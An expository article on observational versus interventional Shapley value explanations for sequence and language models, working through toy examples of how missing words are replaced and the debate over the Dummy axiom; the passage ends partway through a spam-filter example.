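# Observational and interventional Shapley explanations of sequence models

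## Shapley values, sequence models and the problem of a missing word

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input a score for how much it contributed. One popular way to compute the scores is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s. When the rule is applied to a text model, the words are the members and the model's output is the earnings. The calculation also requires the model's output for every smaller group of words, but no text model can run on a sentence with gaps in it. Observational and interventional Shapley explanations are the two main ways of filling those gaps.

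Suppose a classifier reads film reviews and returns the probability that a review is favourable. It returns 0.2 for the two-word review "not good", and 0.5 when both words are missing. Adding the words therefore changes the output by −0.3, which feature attribution has to divide between them. Suppose also that "good" alone would get 0.9 and "not" alone 0.3. Obtaining these last two figures is the hard part, which we set aside for now.

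The simplest approach is to remove each word in turn and measure how much the output changes. *llmSHAP* (2025), a paper on Shapley values for large language models, calls this leave-one-out and treats it as too limited. In the film review, the output is 0.2 with "not" and 0.9 without it, so "not" scores −0.7. The same subtraction gives "good" −0.1. The scores add up to −0.8, but the two words together lower the output by only 0.3. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give the extreme case in their lecture slides *The Shapley Value*, where a group earns 1 if everybody takes part and nothing otherwise. Removing any member loses the whole 1, so each member scores 1 even though the group earns only 1 in total.

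### The Shapley formula

A coalition is a set of players acting together. In feature attribution it is the set of inputs treated as present while the rest count as missing. The value function $v$ gives a number $v(S)$ for every coalition $S$, including the empty one and the full set $N$ of all $n$ players. The Shapley value of player $i$ is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

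The Shapley value of player $i$ is a weighted average of how much the payoff changes when $i$ joins each coalition that lacks $i$.

*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) defines a player's value as the average amount it adds on arrival when the players arrive one by one in random order, with all orders equally likely. Each weight in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three players, a given player arrives first in a third of the orders and last in another third. For each of the other two players, it arrives with only that player before it in a sixth of the orders.

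"Not good" has only two orders.

| Order of arrival | "not" adds | "good" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 |
| "good", then "not" | 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
| Average | −0.45 | +0.15 |

The scores now add up to −0.3, as they should. The score for "good" has also changed sign. Leave-one-out measures the effect of "good" only when "not" is present, while the Shapley value includes the order in which "good" is added first and raises the output.

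A player's Shapley value also depends on whether other players can make the same contribution. In Shapley's own example, one player has a right glove, another has a left glove, and only a pair is worth anything (one dollar). Each player gets $0.50. If a second player with a right glove joins, the two players with right gloves get about $0.17 each, and the player with the left glove gets about $0.67. Two words in a review that carry the same information are like the two right gloves.

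### Four axioms, and what they leave open

The usual case for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule with four properties.

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, the whole difference between everyone being present and no one. (Game theorists usually set $v(\emptyset)=0$.)
- **Symmetry.** If two players add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get the same score.
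- **Additivity.** If a game is the sum of two games, each player's score in it is the sum of that player's scores in the two.
- **Null player.** A player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.

Lists of the Shapley value axioms differ slightly. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives three and includes the null player condition in the efficiency axiom, as Shapley did.

The two-player case shows why the axioms allow only one set of values. The film-review game can be split into three smaller games. In the first, the payoff is +0.4 whenever "good" is present, which is what "good" adds alone. In the second, it is −0.2 whenever "not" is present. These account for +0.2 of a total change of −0.3, so the payoff in the third game must be −0.5 when both words are present and zero otherwise. "Not" is a null player in the first game, so by efficiency "good" gets the full +0.4.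 By the same reasoning, "not" gets the full −0.2 in the second. The words are interchangeable in the third game, so by symmetry each gets −0.25. By additivity, the totals are 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 for "good" and −0.2 − 0.25 = −0.45 for "not". The general proof is similar but uses more games.

*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms determine the Shapley value of a game even when they are imposed only on its subgames and the games formed by adding and subtracting those subgames. Uniqueness therefore does not depend on comparisons with unrelated games. This suits feature attribution, where one model and one sentence define one game.

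The argument so far took the four numbers $v(\emptyset)$, $v(\{\text{not}\})$, $v(\{\text{good}\})$ and $v(N)$ as given. The axioms determine how to divide the credit once we have those numbers, but not how to get them. This is the central criticism in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020). Sundararajan and Najmi list several methods that all compute "the" Shapley value of a prediction but disagree, sometimes badly, because each builds $v$ differently from the model and the data. They think this makes the uniqueness result meaningless as a reason to prefer any one method. They add that the axioms guarantee properties of $v$ that need not carry over to the model itself, so a word that the model ignores, for example, is not automatically a null player.

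### Players and payoffs in a sequence model

A sequence model takes an ordered series of tokens or time steps as input. For text, software splits a passage into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and computes its output from these embeddings.

A recurrent network processes tokens one at a time. Its memory is a list of numbers called the state, and at each step it applies the same rule to the old state and the new token to get the next state. An early token can affect the output only through what remains of it in the state after the later steps, which in a plain recurrent network is often very little. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates, learned in training, that set how much of the memory to keep, overwrite and pass on. A transformer, the design behind today's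 large language models, replaces this running state with attention, which lets each position take a weighted mix of information from other positions. The mix doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, so the model also needs a signal for each token's position.

Most large language models learn to predict the next token. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". A Shapley explanation of that prediction treats the five words of the prompt as players and the probability of "Paris" as the payoff. An explanation of the film-review classifier works the same way, with the probability of "favourable" as the payoff.

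The payoff has to be a single number, but it can be defined in different ways. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, find 26 explanation methods that work by removing inputs, and sort them partly by what they measure when inputs are removed. Many use the predicted probability or its log-odds. Others use the model's error against the true answer, which shows whether a word made the prediction better and not merely higher. Lu and Datta (2022), in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, use the probability of the correct class minus that of the incorrect one. When the payoff depends on text that the model samples at random, the same coalition can have a different payoff each time, so *llmSHAP* averages several draws to get a single number. The paper warns that some of the axioms can fail under this kind of resampling. For example,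 two interchangeable words may get different scores by chance.

The players must also be chosen carefully. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for language models that classify table rows written out as text, gives the example of a prompt containing "Age: 50". Masking only the "5" may leave "Age: 0", and the model then responds as if the person were a newborn. The method therefore treats the whole field as one player and leaves out the label and number together.

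### Something has to stand in

The Shapley calculation needs the classifier's output for "good" when "not" is missing. As Covert and colleagues explain, most models need every feature to make a prediction, so removing one requires first extending the model to a function that accepts a coalition of inputs and depends only on those inputs.

The second condition is easy to break. One common tool for tabular data replaces a missing value with a random draw from all the other values the feature could take. Covert and colleagues point out that the result still depends on the value supposedly removed. Replacing the word "good" with a random word other than "good" would have the same flaw.

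Some early work avoided stand-ins by training a separate model for every coalition. A ten-token sentence then requires 1,024 models, only one of which is the model to be explained. With a single model, the 1,023 coalitions other than the full sentence all have missing tokens, so every value in the formula except $v(N)$ depends on the stand-in.

Deleting a word from a text and closing the gap also shortens the sentence and gives some of the remaining words new neighbours. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) measured the attention between the remaining tokens of a sentence after removing the word "is". This attention rose to 0.12 when "is" was deleted, but only to 0.08 when it was replaced with an "unknown word" token, which kept the other tokens in position. The result comes from one sentence and was measured inside the model rather than at its output, but it shows that deletion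 changes more than the presence of one word.

Padding keeps the positions. *TextGenSHAP* (2023), a method for explaining answers drawn from long documents, puts the pad token, a filler that normally evens out the length of texts, wherever a token is missing. The worry here is that the filler means nothing to the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that models trained on next-token prediction never learned to treat padding or an all-zero embedding as an absence of information. (The argument concerns Integrated Gradients, an attribution method based on the model's gradients, but it applies just as well to any method that uses these stand-ins.)

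A third option is a mask token, the special symbol that marks a hidden word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with one, and claims that this removes the word's meaning without giving the model unfamiliar input. Mask tokens are familiar to a masked language model, which is trained to predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides. For a model trained without them, the claim seems doubtful for the same reason that padding does. Even a familiar mask token may not be neutral. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* avoids mask tokens because a masked language model has learned to fill the blank with a word that fits.

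### One sentence, three outputs

A recurrent network small enough to run by hand shows how much can depend on the way a missing word is handled. Its state is a single number that starts at 0. At each token, the network halves the state and adds the token's weight. The final state is the score, and a positive score means a favourable review. The word "not" has weight −8, and "very" and "good" have weight +1 each. On "not very good", the state goes to −8, then to −4 + 1 = −3, then to −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, a mildly unfavourable score.

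The network's output without "very" depends on how we remove the word. If we delete it, the input becomes "not good" and the state goes from −8 to −4 + 1 = −3. If we replace it with a padding token of weight 0, the state goes from −8 to −4 and then to −2 + 1 = −1. If we replace it with another word, such as "even" with weight −2, the input becomes "not even good" and the state goes from −8 to −4 − 2 = −6 and then to −3 + 1 = −2.

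Following each convention through all eight coalitions gives three sets of Shapley values.

| Stand-in for a missing word | Score without "very" | Value of "not" | Value of "very" | Value of "good" | Score with all words missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (deletion) | −3 | −4.67 | +2.08 | +2.08 | 0 |
| Padding, weight 0 | −1 | −2 | +0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| "even", weight −2 | −2 | −1.5 | +1.5 | +3 | −3.5 |

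All three rows obey the four axioms, and in each the values add up (apart from rounding) to −0.5 minus the figure in the last column. Yet deletion makes "not" more than twice as influential as either other word, while "good" is the most influential in the "even" row. "Very" and "good" tie under deletion because of the symmetry axiom. They have equal weights, and when either is missing the other moves into the same place, so they are interchangeable. Padding keeps each word in its own position, so "good" stays last and is not halved.

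Padding is neutral in the toy example, but a real padding token has its own embedding and may not be neutral. There is also no reason to choose "even" over a thousand other words. A natural response is to average the output over many replacements drawn at random from what is usually called a replacement distribution. This requires deciding whether the draw for the gap in "not … good" should depend on "not" and "good".

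## The observational and interventional definitions, with a worked sentence

The words drawn to fill the gap in "not … good" depend on "not" and "good" in an observational explanation, but not in an interventional one. The two explanations can otherwise use the same model, the same collection of texts to draw replacements from and the same Shapley formula.

### Three value functions

Let $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ be the tokens of the text we want to explain, and let $f(x)$ be the payoff. For a coalition $S$, let $x_S$ be the tokens present and $\bar S$ the positions of the missing tokens. Let $X$ be a random text of the same length from some source, such as the model's training data.

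The observational value function is the average output over random texts that agree with $x$ on every present token:

$$v_{\text{obs}}(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]=\sum_z P(X_{\bar S}=z\mid X_S=x_S)\,f(x_S,z)$$

The interventional value function also keeps the present tokens, but fills the gaps from any random text, whether or not that text contains them:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]=\sum_z P(X_{\bar S}=z)\,f(x_S,z)$$

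Both sums run over all the ways $z$ of filling the gaps and differ only in their weights. For "not … good", the observational sum gives "very" a large weight because it often comes between those two words. In the interventional sum, the weight of "very" is how often it comes second in a three-word text. The word "of" may get more weight than "very" in this sum, although "not of good" is barely grammatical.

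The baseline value function needs no probabilities. It fills every gap from one fixed text $x'$, such as a row of padding tokens:

$$v_{\text{base}}(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$$

A baseline explanation replaces each missing word of "not very good" with, for example, "even". Deleting the missing words fits none of the three formulas, because it changes the length of the text. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, make the equal-length requirement explicit. They write a coalition as a pattern with a placeholder for each missing token, and fill the placeholders from the same positions in another text. The pattern "the # near the #", filled from "a dog chased the cats", becomes "the dog near the cats".

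When no tokens are missing, all three value functions return $f(x)$. When all tokens are missing, the observational and interventional versions both return the average output over random texts. By the efficiency axiom, their scores therefore have the same total, and the choice between them affects only how that total is divided among the tokens. Baseline scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$ instead.

An interventional explanation is also an average of baseline explanations. In Sundararajan and Najmi's description, we draw a whole text at random, use it as the baseline, compute the Shapley values, and average the results over many draws. They also prove that for any baseline there is a distribution of inputs under which the observational scores come as close as we like to the baseline scores. In one such distribution, the tokens are independent and each almost always equals its baseline value. The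 three formulas are therefore closely related, and the scores depend heavily on which distribution we use.

### Model A: a verb that agrees with one noun

In this example, a language model has to predict the verb after "the keys near the cabinets". The verb should be plural because "keys" is plural, and whether "cabinets" is singular or plural doesn't matter. The two nouns are the players, and the other three words stay in place throughout.

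Suppose that in texts of the form "the [noun] near the [noun]", both nouns are plural with probability 0.45, both are singular with probability 0.45, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.05. Each noun is then plural half the time, but when one is plural, the other is too in 90% of cases.

Model A outputs 1, meaning a plural verb, if the first noun is plural, and 0 otherwise. It ignores the other noun completely.

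| Nouns present | Observational value | Interventional value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "keys" | 1 | 1 |
| "cabinets" | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when "cabinets" is present and "keys" is missing. The observational draw for the gap is conditioned on "cabinets", so it is plural with probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. The interventional draw is plural with probability 0.5, as it would be next to any noun.

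Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley values. In the observational version, "keys" adds 0.5 if it arrives first and 0.1 if it arrives after "cabinets", which averages to 0.3. "Cabinets" adds 0.4 if it arrives first and nothing otherwise, which averages to 0.2. In the interventional version, "keys" adds 0.5 in either order and "cabinets" never adds anything, so the scores are 0.5 and 0. Both pairs add up to 0.5, as they must. (A baseline explanation with "the key near the cabinet" as the fixed text would give 1 and 0.)

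Model A ignores "cabinets", but the word gets two-fifths of the observational credit because it is good evidence about the missing noun. Researchers disagree about whether such a word should get any credit.

The gap between the two explanations depends on how strongly the nouns are related. Let $a$ be the probability that they match, with each noun still plural half the time. The observational scores are then $0.75-a/2$ for "keys" and $a/2-0.25$ for "cabinets". At $a=0.5$ the nouns are independent, and the scores are 0.5 and 0, the same as the interventional ones. At $a=1$ the nouns always match, and each gets 0.25. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses this extreme case, with two inputs that are always equal and a model that copies one of them.

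The agreement at $a=0.5$ is one case of a general rule. If all the inputs are independent, the present tokens give no information about the missing ones, so the weights in the two sums are equal for every coalition, and so are the Shapley values. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the rule with the model $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$, where each input averages zero and the input to explain is (1, 1, 1). With independent inputs, both versions give scores of 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.8, the observational scores become 1, 2.4 and 2.6, while the interventional scores stay the same.

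Words in real text depend heavily on one another. If they were independent, the earlier words in a sentence would not help predict the next one, and a language model would have little to learn. We should therefore expect the observational and interventional explanations to differ for text.

### Competing names, and the two meanings of SHAP

Different papers use different names for the same value functions.

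| Value function | Other names |
|---|---|
| Observational | Conditional; conditional expectations Shapley (CES); conditional SHAP |
| Interventional | Marginal; unconditional; random baseline (RBShap); interventional SHAP |
| Baseline | Baseline Shapley (BShap); baseline SHAP; static baseline |

The word "interventional" comes from the study of causes, where intervening on a variable means setting its value instead of observing it.

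Some of these names are easy to misread. Chen and colleagues call both kinds of average a "conditional expectation", one observational and one interventional, as do Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*. "Conditional" alone therefore doesn't always mean the observational version. "Marginal" can also be misread, because every Shapley value is an average of what economists call marginal contributions, whichever value function is used.

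*Shapley Explanations*, an online review of these methods, objects to treating "interventional", "marginal" and "unconditional" as synonyms. It reserves "interventional" for a different calculation, in which changing one input also changes whatever that input causes in the real world. Its example is a loan applicant who always saves a fixed share of their income. Writing a higher income on the form changes only one input to the model, but earning a higher income would also raise the savings balance. Unlike the interventional formula above, this calculation needs a causal model of the inputs.

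The best-known name is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), and it can refer to either version. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define SHAP values as the Shapley values of a conditional expectation, which is the observational value function. Because this is hard to compute exactly, they offer two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the inputs are independent, and it turns the observational average into the interventional one. The second is that the model is linear, which lets them replace the average output with the output at the average input. That is a baseline value function, with the average input as the fixed stand-in. (The average of a singular and a plural noun is not a word, so for text this last step only makes sense with embeddings.)

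For Model A, assuming independence changes the scores from 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0, which is a poor approximation to the observational explanation. The approximation would be exact if the nouns were independent.

Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, shows where the assumption enters. It first estimates $v(S)$ for many coalitions $S$ by filling in the missing inputs. It then uses weighted least squares to fit one score per input, so that the scores in each coalition sum as closely as possible to $v(S) - v(\emptyset)$. The weights are chosen so that the fitted scores are the Shapley values.

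With two players, the fit can be done by hand. In the observational version of Model A, "keys" alone raises the output by 0.5 and "cabinets" alone raises it by 0.4. The scores must add up to 0.5, but these effects add up to 0.9, so the best fit subtracts 0.2 from each, giving 0.3 and 0.2. In the interventional version, the separate effects are 0.5 and 0, which already add up to 0.5 and need no adjustment. The fitting step works equally well for both explanations, which differ only in how the method fills in the missing words.

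This explains why descriptions of Kernel SHAP can seem to contradict each other. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, say it is meant to estimate the observational values. Marzouk and colleagues list it among the algorithms that typically compute interventional ones. Both are right, because the method usually computes something other than what it is meant to estimate. Software packages also differ. According to *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025), the popular shap package mainly estimates marginal values, while the shapr package estimates conditional ones. Two analysts can therefore both report "SHAP values" for the same prediction but have computed different quantities.

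### Model B: two nouns that match

The term "interventional" doesn't specify how to draw replacements when several words are missing. We can draw them jointly, by copying them all from the same random text. The replacements are then independent of the words that are present but keep their usual relations to one another. We can also draw each replacement from a different random text, which removes those relations too.

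Some methods draw the missing inputs jointly, and others draw each one separately. Janzing and colleagues say the draw should be joint, because setting some inputs by hand leaves the dependences among the others intact. Covert and colleagues classify Quantitative Input Influence, a method that predates SHAP, as one that draws each missing input separately. Marzouk and colleagues give a formula for the interventional value function that draws a whole text at once, but in words they describe replacing each missing feature with an independently drawn value, which could mean either a joint or a separate draw.

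The choice makes no difference for Model A, because its output depends on only one of the nouns. It also makes no difference for any model whose output is a sum of separate contributions from the tokens, because the average of that sum depends only on how often each token occurs in each position.

The small recurrent network that scored "not very good" is such a model. Its score is a quarter of the first word's weight, plus half of the second word's, plus all of the third's. For linear models, Lundberg and Lee give each input's interventional score as its coefficient times its difference from its average. If the replacement words have an average weight of −1 in every position, "not" gets ¼ × (−8 + 1) = −1.75, "very" gets ½ × (1 + 1) = 1 and "good" gets 1 + 1 = 2. Drawing the replacements jointly or one by one gives the same scores.

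Most real sequence models are not sums of this kind, and neither is Model B, a simple model that outputs 1 if the two nouns match in number and 0 if they don't.

| | Observational | Interventional, drawn jointly | Interventional, drawn one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value with neither noun | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Value with "keys" only | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value with "cabinets" only | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
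| Value with both nouns | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Credit for each noun | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Interaction between the nouns | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

When both nouns are missing, drawing them jointly produces a matching pair 90% of the time, the same rate as in real texts. Drawing them separately produces a match only half the time. When one noun is missing, there is only one word to draw, so the two interventional columns agree. The nouns are interchangeable in Model B, so each gets half of the total credit. That total is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 with joint draws and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with separate draws. Each noun therefore gets five times as much credit with separate draws, although both explanations are "interventional".

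Sundararajan and Najmi make the same point with a smaller example. Their model multiplies two inputs that are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the total credit is 0.5 if we draw the missing inputs jointly and 0.75 if we draw them separately. They conclude that forcing inputs to be independent is different from having inputs that are already independent.

The last row of the table measures how much the nouns do together beyond what they do separately. For two players, this Shapley interaction is

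$$v(\{\text{keys, cabinets}\})-v(\{\text{keys}\})-v(\{\text{cabinets}\})+v(\emptyset)$$

The figure is 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.9 = 0.1 under the observational definition. Under the interventional definition, it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 0.9 with joint draws and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 with separate draws.

The observational and joint interventional columns both give each noun a credit of 0.05, but the underlying games are very different. In the observational game, whichever noun is added first changes nothing, and the other raises the output by 0.1. In the joint interventional game, the noun added first lowers the output by 0.4, because it sits next to a random noun, and the other raises it by 0.5. Changing a single noun therefore has a large effect with joint draws, which a reader would miss by looking only at the attributions, since they make the nouns seem unimportant in both games.

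Going through the possible baselines shows where the interventional figures come from. If the baseline is "the key near the cabinet", Model B's output starts at 1, falls to 0 when one singular noun is replaced with a plural, and returns to 1 when the other is replaced too. Each noun gets −1 in one order and +1 in the other, so its score is 0, while the interaction is 2. A baseline with two plural nouns changes nothing. Only the mixed baselines give positive scores. With "the key near the cabinets", for example, replacing "key" with "keys" raises the output from 0 to 1 in either order, so "keys" gets the full credit.

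The final scores therefore depend on how often each baseline comes up. With joint draws, a singular noun followed by a plural one comes up 5% of the time, so "keys" gets 0.05, and two singular nouns come up 45% of the time, so the interaction is 0.9. With separate draws, each of these baselines comes up 25% of the time, so "keys" gets 0.25 and the interaction is 0.5. An interventional explanation of text is incomplete unless it states how the missing words were drawn.

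### Where the replacement words come from

Jumelet and Zuidema tried four replacement distributions on sequence models. These differ in what the choice of a replacement word takes into account.

| Replacement distribution | Position in the text | Other missing words | Words still present | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | No | No | No | Interventional |
| Word frequencies by position | Yes | No | No | Interventional |
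| Joint sample of the missing block | Yes | Yes | No | Interventional |
| Sample conditioned on the remaining words | Yes | Yes | Yes | Observational |

Drawing words by their overall frequency is the crudest of the four. The most common English words include "the" and "of", so "the keys near the cabinets" would often turn into strings like "the of near the cabinets". Drawing by frequency at each position works somewhat better. The second word of a sentence is more often a noun when the first is "the", but counts by position combine these sentences with all the others, so a verb or preposition is still quite likely.

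A joint sample copies all the missing words from one text. If both nouns are missing, "a dog chased the cats" supplies "dog" and "cats" together. If only one word is missing, this is the same as sampling that word by its frequency at that position. Joint sampling therefore only helps for coalitions with several gaps, including the empty coalition, which sets the total credit.

Only the conditioned sample depends on the remaining words. Given "the … near the cabinets", words such as "dishes" or "shelves" would be more likely, and the noun would be plural as often as it is in real texts.

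Whichever distribution we choose, it has to come from a particular collection of texts. To explain a language model that judges whether English sentences are acceptable, Jumelet and Zuidema counted words in 100,000 sentences from the Google Books corpus. In their experiments with small artificial languages, they drew whole baselines from either well-formed or deliberately corrupted strings. We would face a similar choice with a film-review classifier, because replacements from other reviews would contain far more praise and complaint than replacements from an encyclopedia.

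The three interventional distributions need only counts or copied words. The observational one is harder because it needs texts that match the present words. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the direct approach, which averages the model's output over the training examples that agree with the input on the present features. Matching examples become scarce as more features are present. Suppose a corpus contains many sentences with "keys" in second place, but only the sentence being explained also has "cabinets" in fifth place. Once both nouns are present, the average is $f(x)$, so every word added later gets no credit in that order. In the worst case, each feature value occurs only in the example itself, and all the features get equal scores regardless of how the model uses them.

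One remedy is to count near matches as well as exact ones. Sundararajan and Najmi tried this on a diabetes model with numerical inputs. They found that the scores depended on how near a match had to be, and that it was unclear how to choose that threshold. For words, it is not obvious what counts as a near match.

Jumelet and Zuidema avoided the problem in their artificial languages by generating every string up to a certain length and sampling from those that matched. This can't be done for English, and they left the observational version out of their English experiment. They suggest using a masked language model to supply the missing words, as Kim and colleagues had done with BERT, an early model of this type.

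When a sentence has several gaps, a masked language model predicts a separate distribution for each one, and drawing each word from its own distribution loses the relation between the words. With both nouns missing, the drawn nouns would match only half the time, so Model B's value for the empty coalition would be 0.5 instead of 0.9. The credit for each noun would rise from 0.05 to 0.25, and the interaction would change from 0.1 to −0.3. Filling one gap first, then predicting the other with that word in place, avoids this error.

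Mistakes by the model that fills the gaps also affect the explanation. Suppose that, given "cabinets", this second model makes the missing noun plural only 70% of the time instead of 90%. The observational scores for Model A then change from 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.1. This halves the credit for "cabinets", although neither Model A nor the sentence has changed.

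## Whether a word the model ignores should get credit

Model A never uses "cabinets", yet the word gets 0.2 of the 0.5 points of credit in the observational explanation and nothing in the interventional one. Critics of observational Shapley values build their case on examples like this. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation of a model should describe that model.
2. An input that never changes the output plays no part in the model.
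3. Observational Shapley values can give such an input a score other than zero.
4. Observational Shapley values therefore do not explain the model.

Observational Shapley values can give credit to inputs the model doesn't use, and nobody disputes this. People disagree about what counts as playing a part in the model's output, and about whether those who ask for an explanation always want a description of the model.

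### The Dummy axiom

Sundararajan and Najmi turn the critics' complaint into a formal requirement. They call feature $i$ a dummy if changing it never changes the output, whatever the other features are:

$$f(x_i;\,x_{N\setminus i})=f(x_i';\,x_{N\setminus i})\quad\text{for all } x_i,\;x_i',\;x_{N\setminus i}$$

The Dummy axiom requires every dummy to get zero attribution. Unlike the null player axiom, it concerns the model $f$ and not the value function $v$, so whether Shapley values satisfy it depends on how we build $v$.

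Interventional values always satisfy the dummy axiom, which requires that a word the model ignores get zero credit. If the model ignores "cabinets", its output is the same whether that position holds "cabinets" or a random noun. Adding the word to a coalition therefore never changes $v_{\text{int}}$, and every term in the Shapley formula is zero. Baseline values satisfy the axiom for the same reason. Observational values can break it because adding "cabinets" also changes which words we draw for the remaining gaps.

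Sundararajan and Najmi give an extreme example with two numerical features and the model $f(x,y)=y^2$. The input to explain is (5, 5), which is very rare, and the rest of the data are evenly split between (1, 1) and (1, 2). The average output is about 2.5 and the output for (5, 5) is 25, which leaves about 22.5 to divide between the features. Knowing that either feature is 5 is enough to identify the rare input, so either one alone raises the expected output to 25. Each feature therefore gets about 11.25, although the model doesn't use $x$.

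They found the same problem in the diabetes model. They had fitted it with lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so it used only three of the ten measurements. The other seven still got observational credit. Some of that credit may come from the scarcity of exact matches among the 442 patients.

Features the model does use can also get misleading scores. Another of their examples is the model $100x+y$, with three equally common inputs: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). When $x=1$, raising $y$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but the observational score of $y$ falls from about +16.1 to −7.9. In these data $y=0$ occurs only with $x=1$, so most of the score for $y$ comes from what $y$ reveals about $x$. Someone reading the scores could easily conclude that the model penalises high values of $y$.

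The interventional version can also fail an axiom when it is applied to $f$ instead of $v$. Suppose the model adds two independent inputs. Each is either 1 or 2, but the first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in only 10%. For the input (2, 2), both versions give the first input 0.1 and the second 0.9, although the model treats them identically. Sundararajan and Najmi count results like this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues disagree, because the second value is farther from its average and so accounts for more of the unusual output. We find their reply convincing, but it also shows that not every axiom has to hold for $f$, so applying Dummy to $f$ needs a separate argument.

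### Changing the input without changing the world

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true features of an object from the inputs we give the model. The two are normally equal, but we can give the model any input we like. In text, the true feature is the word the writer chose, and the input is the token at that position. The inputs cause the output in the sense that the computer calculates the output from them. Their argument requires no other causal knowledge, such as why writers put certain words together.

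On this view, finding out what an input contributes means setting it by hand and leaving the others as they would usually be. The standard notation for setting a variable is the do-operator, and the expected output is then

$$E[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$$

The right-hand side is the interventional value function. Janzing and colleagues use three inputs with a hidden common cause to show why observing a value differs from setting it. Observing the first input changes what we expect the other two to be, so the expected output changes partly because of them. Setting the first input doesn't change what we expect the other two to be.

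They conclude that the original SHAP software was right to compute the interventional average, although Lundberg and Lee had offered it as an approximation of the observational average. They therefore consider later attempts to approximate the observational average more closely a step backwards.

Their experiments add little to this argument. The experiments compared both kinds of score for linear models, first on simulated data with three and ten features and then on real motion readings from smartphones. The interventional scores came closer to the "true" contributions. But the paper defines the true contribution of an input as its coefficient times its distance from its average, which is the interventional Shapley value of a linear model. The experiments therefore measure how far apart the two versions are, and could not have favoured the observational one.

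The causal argument has nonetheless been influential. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the original SHAP authors came to favour the interventional version for its causal interpretation. But opinion is still divided, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the observational version as the standard one.

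*Shapley Explanations* objects that Janzing and colleagues treat every question as a question about the model. Someone might instead ask about the world, for example how the classifier's output would differ if the reviewer had liked the film less. A less satisfied reviewer would have written many words differently, and setting one token by hand doesn't reproduce that. This is a fair limit on the causal argument, but observational values don't answer such questions either. They show which words tend to accompany which outputs, but, as the paper itself points out, they can't separate cause from coincidence.

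### What "plays no part" can mean

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish several ways a feature can be irrelevant. It is functionally irrelevant if the model's output never depends on it, which makes it a dummy. It is conditionally irrelevant if it adds no information about the outcome once we know all the other features, and marginally irrelevant if it gives no information on its own.

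If we take Model A's output as the outcome, "cabinets" is irrelevant in the functional and conditional senses but not in the marginal one. Someone who already knows "keys" learns nothing more from "cabinets", but someone who knows only "cabinets" can raise their estimate of the probability of a plural verb from 0.5 to 0.9. The observational Shapley value averages the contributions of "cabinets" in these two situations.

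Raskutti and colleagues prove that functional and conditional irrelevance coincide under certain conditions, mainly that the features fully determine the outcome and that the other features do not determine the one in question. Text often comes close to breaking the second condition. If the two nouns always matched in number, "keys" would be conditionally irrelevant, because "cabinets" would already reveal the answer. Yet "keys" is the only word Model A uses. Information about the output is therefore a poor guide to how the model computes it, and the critics' second premise can be relied on only if "plays no part" means "is functionally irrelevant".

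Even then, Dummy covers only inputs that don't affect the output for any text. An input can matter for some texts but have no effect in the one we are explaining. Suppose a filter flags a two-word message if at least one word is on a spam list, and each word is independently on the list half the time. In the message "prize today", only "prize" is on the list. Since the words are independent, the observational and interventional versions agree.

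| Words present | Value |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 |
| "prize" | 1 |
| "today" | 0.5 |
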